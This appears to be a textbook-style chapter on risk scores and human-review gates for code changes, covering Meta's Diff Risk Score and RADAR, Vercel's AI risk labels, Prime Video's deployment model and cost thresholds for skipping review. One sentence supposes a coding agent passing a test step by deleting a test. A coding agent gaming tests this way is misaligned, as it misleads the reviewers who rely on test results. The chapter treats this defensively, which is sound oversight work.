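The symbol ⊨ means that its left side guarantees its right side. *P* is the program, *S* the specification, *W* the assumptions about the world the program runs in, and *R* what people actually need. A proof about the code establishes the first condition, but the second can still fail.

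Suppose the specification for the refund tool requires that no refund exceed what the customer paid. A tool that ignores earlier refunds meets this specification, and a proof can confirm it, yet the tool could pay back the same $40 twice. Subtracting earlier refunds from the limit would correct the specification, but the proof would still depend on the assumption that the database is up to date and stores amounts in the unit the tool expects.

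Models can help find gaps in a specification. In the study by Sion and April, verifiers that received the specification before the code produced at least one open question in 91% of runs. For a document storage service, common questions were whether an empty payment key was valid and how to compare letters outside the basic English alphabet. No question covered whether an administrator may read other people's documents, which a company would want to decide before releasing the service.

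## Risk scores and gates in the merge pipeline

A change can meet its specification, pass its tests and still cause problems after release, so software teams run several checks in sequence. Near the end, they decide whether a person must read the change before it is merged. Some companies now base that decision partly on a risk score.

### One change from submission to release

Suppose a coding agent fixes the refund tool so that it subtracts earlier refunds from the limit. In a pipeline with all the checks described so far, the pull request would go through these steps:

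1. CI builds the program. If the build fails, the agent gets the error and tries again.
2. CI runs the ordinary tests, such as a $30 refund on a $40 order that has already had $20 back.
3. CI replays past incidents. A cut-point test sends the stored call for $8,841 to the new version of the tool and checks that it refuses.
4. An automated reviewer such as OpenAI's examines the diff and posts comments. If the agent changes the code in response, CI repeats the first three steps.
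5. A model gives the final diff a risk score.
6. A low-risk diff merges automatically, and any other goes to a person. This one affects payments, so a sensible rule would send it to a person whatever its score.
7. After the merge, the company releases the new version to a small share of customers and watches for errors before releasing it to everyone.

A failure in the first three steps blocks the change, while the score only affects who reviews it. A harmless change with a high score gets one unnecessary review, but a faulty change with a low score misses the last check before release.

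The agent could also pass the second step by deleting a test. A team should therefore have a person review any diff that removes or weakens tests.

### More code than reviewers can read

Companies are automating the sixth step because agents have made the amount of code grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in April 2026, when engineers each merged about 2.3 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

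The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
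| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that many defects don't lead to a revert, and that the revert rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so the growth in volume may be larger than elsewhere.

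In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that diffs per developer rose by 51% over one year and significant lines per human-merged diff rose by 106%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth in diffs to agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Open-source projects show a weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in AI-related repositories, pull requests with traces of AI authorship typically got a human review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it.

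Automated comments alone may not relieve reviewers. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who had adopted AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The tools may still help, since teams with the heaviest load may be the most likely to adopt them. But reviewers who still have to approve every change save only part of the work.

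### What Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a diff is to cause a severe incident after release. Abreu, Murali and colleagues developed it for periods such as weekends and Black Friday, when Meta had previously stopped nearly all changes (*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, 2024). With the score, the company could hold back only the riskiest changes.

The training labels are unusually good because experts at Meta review every severe incident and identify its cause, which is often a particular diff. Researchers who predict faulty changes normally start from a later bug fix and guess which earlier change introduced the bug. The training data contained 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 (0.23%) had caused a severe incident.

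The best model in 2024 was a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama that Meta had trained further on its own code and past diffs. It received a diff's title, test plan and code changes, and learned to output "1" if the diff had caused an incident and "0" if it hadn't. The risk score is the probability the model assigns to "1".

The researchers then ranked 181,052 later diffs, which had caused 305 severe incidents, and counted how many of those incidents came from the riskiest part of the ranking. If the company blocked a random 5% of diffs, it would catch about 5% of the incidents. The model did much better:

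| Diffs blocked | Incidents caught | Blocked diffs per incident caught |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% (about 9,050) | 26.2% (80) | 113 |
| Riskiest 10% (about 18,100) | 42.3% (129) | 140 |
| Riskiest 50% (about 90,500) | 88.5% (270) | 335 |

In "Block 5% to catch 26%", the 26% is recall. Precision is below 1%, which is acceptable if a block means only a short delay or a second review. "Catch" also overstates the result, because a block prevents an incident only if someone then finds the fault.

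These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Meta has since extended the score to about 20 uses. As an example of the model's aim, Adams and colleagues mention catching 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of diffs, but they give no test result to support this.

### Sending the riskiest changes to an extra reviewer

A good risk score is useful only if people respond to it well. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026), in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, tested one response in a randomised experiment at Meta. The experiment covered 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% over five weeks. Half went through the normal process, and for the other half the program assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience and warned the author if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could still merge after giving a reason.

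| Outcome | Change compared with the normal process |
|---|---|
| Diffs that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6.2% |
| Versions per diff | +4.9% |
| Time from first publication to merge | +0.5% |

Because the diffs were assigned at random, the new process very probably caused these differences. It made people discuss and revise risky changes more, with almost no delay. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra reviewer from that of the warning.

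The experiment also didn't measure incidents. A lower final score could mean a safer diff, but authors may have made edits that lowered the score without removing the danger. A change in incidents would have been difficult to detect. At the 2024 rate for the riskiest 5%, each half of the experiment would have had about 70 incidents, so only a drop of roughly a third or more would have stood out from chance.

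A second experiment, on 5,372 diffs, compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer. Reviewers chosen by the new method, which gives more weight to recent work with the author and the code, made 9.9% more comments and accepted 7.8% more diffs. The share of diffs that ended below the threshold didn't change significantly.

### How RADAR merges changes without a reviewer

Meta also uses the score at the other end of the ranking, to find changes that may not need a person at all. RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026, handles a diff from an automated source like this:

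1. **Source.** RADAR identifies what produced the diff. A coding agent called RACER, for example, works from runbooks, which are stored instructions for one kind of change, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its diffs over the past 60 days caused no production incidents and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also caps how many diffs a runbook can merge per day and permanently excludes some runbooks.
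2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by financial-reporting law and anything that requires an additional review.
3. **Risk score.** The diff must fall within the safest part of the ranking. A threshold of P20 admits the safest 20% of diffs, and P50 the safest 50%.
4. **Model review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each change into categories. It accepts the diff only if every change is in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security fault or a large structural change rules the diff out.
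5. **Delay.** An accepted diff waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it. Then it merges.

A diff that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. The thresholds depend on where the diff came from:

| Source | Usual risk threshold | Does a model review each diff? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that makes the same kind of edit everywhere | None | No, people approve the program once |
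| A RACER runbook on Meta's list of proven ones | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Safest 20% | Yes |
| A person | Safest 5% | Yes |

For a person's diff, RADAR also checks the author's role and whether the author's team is on call. If the diff passes, the author can merge at once and have someone review it afterwards. A stricter second check can remove the need for the later review too.

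Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has loosened the risk threshold for automated diffs so far that whether they pass depends mostly on the model review. Adams and colleagues don't report how often diffs with a confidence of 8 turn out to be faulty, so it's hard to judge how safe that choice is.

### What the RADAR results show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. This shows that a large company can run such a system on a large share of its code changes, but the evidence about its effects is much weaker.

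Meta loosened the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, and the approval rate afterwards was 60.3%. The paper gives no approval rate from before the change, so readers can't tell how many more diffs the looser threshold let through. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer, but they report incidents and reverts for the whole period together, and that conclusion requires separate figures for before and after the change.

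The paper also states that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. If it means that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, the reduction would be about 77%. The median time in review was 35% lower. Simple diffs would probably move faster under any process, and the paper doesn't describe its statistical model in enough detail to show how well it adjusts for this.

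Diffs reviewed by RADAR caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other diffs, and people reverted them at one third of the rate. But RADAR selects diffs that look safe, so these diffs should cause fewer incidents even if its review has no effect.

The 2024 test shows roughly how strong this selection is. The safer half of the ranking contained 35 of the 305 incidents and the riskier half contained 270, so the incident rate was about eight times lower in the safer half. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and accepts only certain kinds of change, which should widen the gap further.

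Automation could even have made things worse. Suppose human review prevents half of all incidents, and the numbers per 100,000 diffs are:

| | Incidents without human review | Incidents with human review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk diffs | 10 | 5 |
| Other diffs | 1,000 | 500 |

If the company merges low-risk diffs automatically and has people review the rest, the automatic merges have 10 incidents and the reviewed ones have 500. The incident rate for automatic merges is one fiftieth of the rate for reviewed ones, as at Meta, but dropping human review has doubled their incidents from 5 to 10.

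A company could make a fair comparison between similar low-risk diffs with and without human review by sending a random 5% of eligible diffs to a person. Meta hasn't reported such a test, but its experts examined each incident from a RADAR diff and concluded that human review would not have caught any of them. This finding is more relevant than the one-to-fifty ratio, though such judgements are hard to make fairly once the outcome is known.

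### Vercel's two labels

Vercel, a website hosting company, compared low-risk changes with other low-risk changes. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how a Gemini model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request in the repository and labels its risk HIGH or LOW. Changes to payments, security, stored data or infrastructure should be labelled HIGH and go to a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation and tests should be labelled LOW and can merge without human review.

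Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files always counts as HIGH, and files with designated owners always need human review. A change also needs human review if the model fails or returns an invalid answer. Vercel calls this "fail-open", but in the terms used earlier, the merge gate fails closed.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. First, the model labelled pull requests without affecting anything, while the team spent about three weeks improving its instructions. Then engineers could see the labels and dispute them. In the third phase, changes labelled LOW could merge without a required review. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop if reverts exceeded 5.1%, three times the usual rate.

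Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that were reviewed. The difference could easily be chance, since both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time if the two groups were equally safe. The pull requests also weren't randomly assigned, because authors could still ask for a review and may have done so when unsure. The result is good evidence that skipping review didn't cause many reverts in this repository, but it doesn't rule out a small increase or faults that nobody reverted.

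The labels are less reliable for the most sensitive changes. The model labelled 92% of security-related pull requests HIGH and the rest LOW. Some of the LOW ones may have been harmless, and the rule on designated owners may have caught others. Human review also failed in the trial. The one change that caused an incident and a rollback was labelled HIGH, and a person had approved it.

### Prime Video's deployment model

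Amazon's Prime Video stops all code changes during major live broadcasts, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe a model they built to flag the risky changes to a person, without blocking any itself.

A language model first measures features of the code, such as how deeply its conditions are nested, and classifies the type of change. Standard code checkers count style violations. A conventional statistical model then predicts the risk from these features. The researchers tested it on 2,980 changes, of which 149 had led to incidents:

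| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model on the extracted features | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given six labelled examples | 15.7% | 77.9% |

Asking a language model directly for a verdict caught about as many risky changes but raised far more false alarms. This is a reason to be cautious about systems like Vercel's, though Vercel's model sorts changes by type, which is easier than predicting incidents. Code complexity was also a much better predictor than the number of changed lines.

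The 92.6% is probably too optimistic. Kurup and colleagues split the data at random into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine. The model could learn from later changes when predicting earlier ones, which is impossible in live use. Abreu and colleagues avoided this by testing only on diffs made after those in the training data. Risky changes are also much more common at Prime Video than at Meta. If only 0.17% of changes were risky, as at Meta, precision would fall to about 29% with the same error rates.

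Prime Video's next planned step was to run the model silently during live events, as Vercel did in its first phase. Until it does, the evidence for using the model in a live pipeline is much weaker than its precision suggests.

### When to merge without a review

A company can choose its threshold by comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that a change causes a failure if nobody reviews it, *L* the cost of that failure, and *R* the cost of a review, including the delay. If a review would catch every failure, the company should merge automatically when

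*p*·*L* < *R*, or *p* < *R*/*L*.

Real reviews miss some failures. If a review catches a share *c* of them, its expected total cost is *R* + (1 − *c*)·*p*·*L*. Merging automatically costs *p*·*L*, which is less when

*p* < *R*/(*c*·*L*).

With a review cost of $50, the thresholds for three kinds of change might be:

| Change | Cost of a failure | Threshold if review catches everything | Threshold if review catches half |
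|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | $500 | 10% | 20% |
| Ordinary new feature | $10,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Limit in the refund tool | $200,000 | 0.025% | 0.05% |

One threshold for the whole company would therefore be a mistake. In Meta's 2024 test, even the safer half of diffs caused severe incidents at an average rate of 0.039%. That rate is above the stricter threshold for the refund tool, so a person should normally review any change to the tool's limit.

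If reviewers approve most changes without comment, they may have stopped reading, and *c* may be close to zero. The formula's threshold then rises until nearly everything merges automatically. Vercel argues for merging low-risk changes automatically because over half of its pull requests had been approved with no comments. For changes to payments, it is better to give reviewers fewer changes and more time, which raises *c*.

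The calculation requires a calibrated probability. Suppose 1,000 new features each have a score of 0.4%, just below the 0.5% threshold:

| True failure rate | Failures if all merge automatically | Cost of those failures | Cost of reviewing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, as scored | 4 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 2% | 20 | $200,000 | $50,000 |

If the score is right, merging automatically saves $10,000. If the true failure rate is five times the predicted rate, it loses $150,000, assuming reviewers would have caught every failure.

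A score that is too high wastes reviewers' time instead. For example, Meta trained its 2024 model on data with one incident for every five harmless diffs, but the real ratio was one to nearly 600. If the model was calibrated on its training mix, a raw score of 37% would correspond to a real risk of only about 0.5%. A team that compared raw scores with the 0.5% threshold would unnecessarily send every change with a raw score between 0.5% and 37% to a reviewer.

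Meta avoids this problem by using percentiles, which depend only on the ranking. But a percentile doesn't measure how much damage a failure is likely to do. If every diff became twice as risky, the safest 50% would still include the same diffs, and RADAR would admit as many as before.

Small teams will struggle to check calibration at such low failure rates. If 5 of 1,000 automatic merges fail, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%. They could instead start by automatically merging the kinds of change where a failure would do little harm and be easy to undo.

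### Checking automatic merges afterwards

A risk threshold may become outdated within months, so someone has to keep checking the changes that merge without review. Reverts and incidents are the easiest signals to track, and Vercel examines them weekly. Its engineers can also dispute a label, and the team adds confirmed mistakes to the model's test set. But engineers report only the mistakes they notice, and they may not notice a faulty change labeled LOW.

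Reviewing a random sample of automatic merges fills part of that gap. If people review 300 of them and find no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews with no serious faults. A team can review extra changes near the threshold, where it is most likely to find mistakes, but should exclude them when estimating the overall rate. It should also plant a few known faults in the sample to test the reviewers.

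The gate also affects the training data for the next risk model. When a reviewer fixes a risky change before the merge, it causes no incident, so the records list it as harmless. A model trained on those records may learn that such changes are safe. Engineers should therefore keep the original version of each change and label the faults that reviewers found in it.

### When a model changes

Abreu and colleagues warn that a risk model may get worse over time and need retraining. Switching to a new coding agent can make it worse suddenly. If the old agent wrote confusing code when it was unsure and the new one writes tidy code with subtler mistakes, a risk model that relies on complexity will score the new mistakes as safe. Replacing the review model can also shift the results, because a confidence of 8 may not mean the same thing from the new model as from the old one.

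A team can test a new risk or review model on past changes with known outcomes, then run it silently alongside the old one before it affects any merges. A new coding agent requires fresh evidence, because old changes don't contain its mistakes. RADAR's 60-day record for each runbook is a sensible safeguard, but a record from one model is weaker evidence about the next. A cautious team would restart the record after a major model change and keep the daily cap low until the record is long enough.

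### Renewing old recordings

Replayed incidents also go out of date. Suppose the refund tool now requires an order number, but the stored call is still `refund(amount=8841)`. The tool rejects the call because the order number is missing, so the test would pass even if someone had deleted the refund limit.

Recording the run again with the current model may not help, because the model may no longer make the mistake. An engineer should instead add the order number to the stored call and keep the wrong amount. The test should then check both the refusal and the reason for it. To confirm that the test still works, she can remove the limit from a copy of the tool and check that the test fails.
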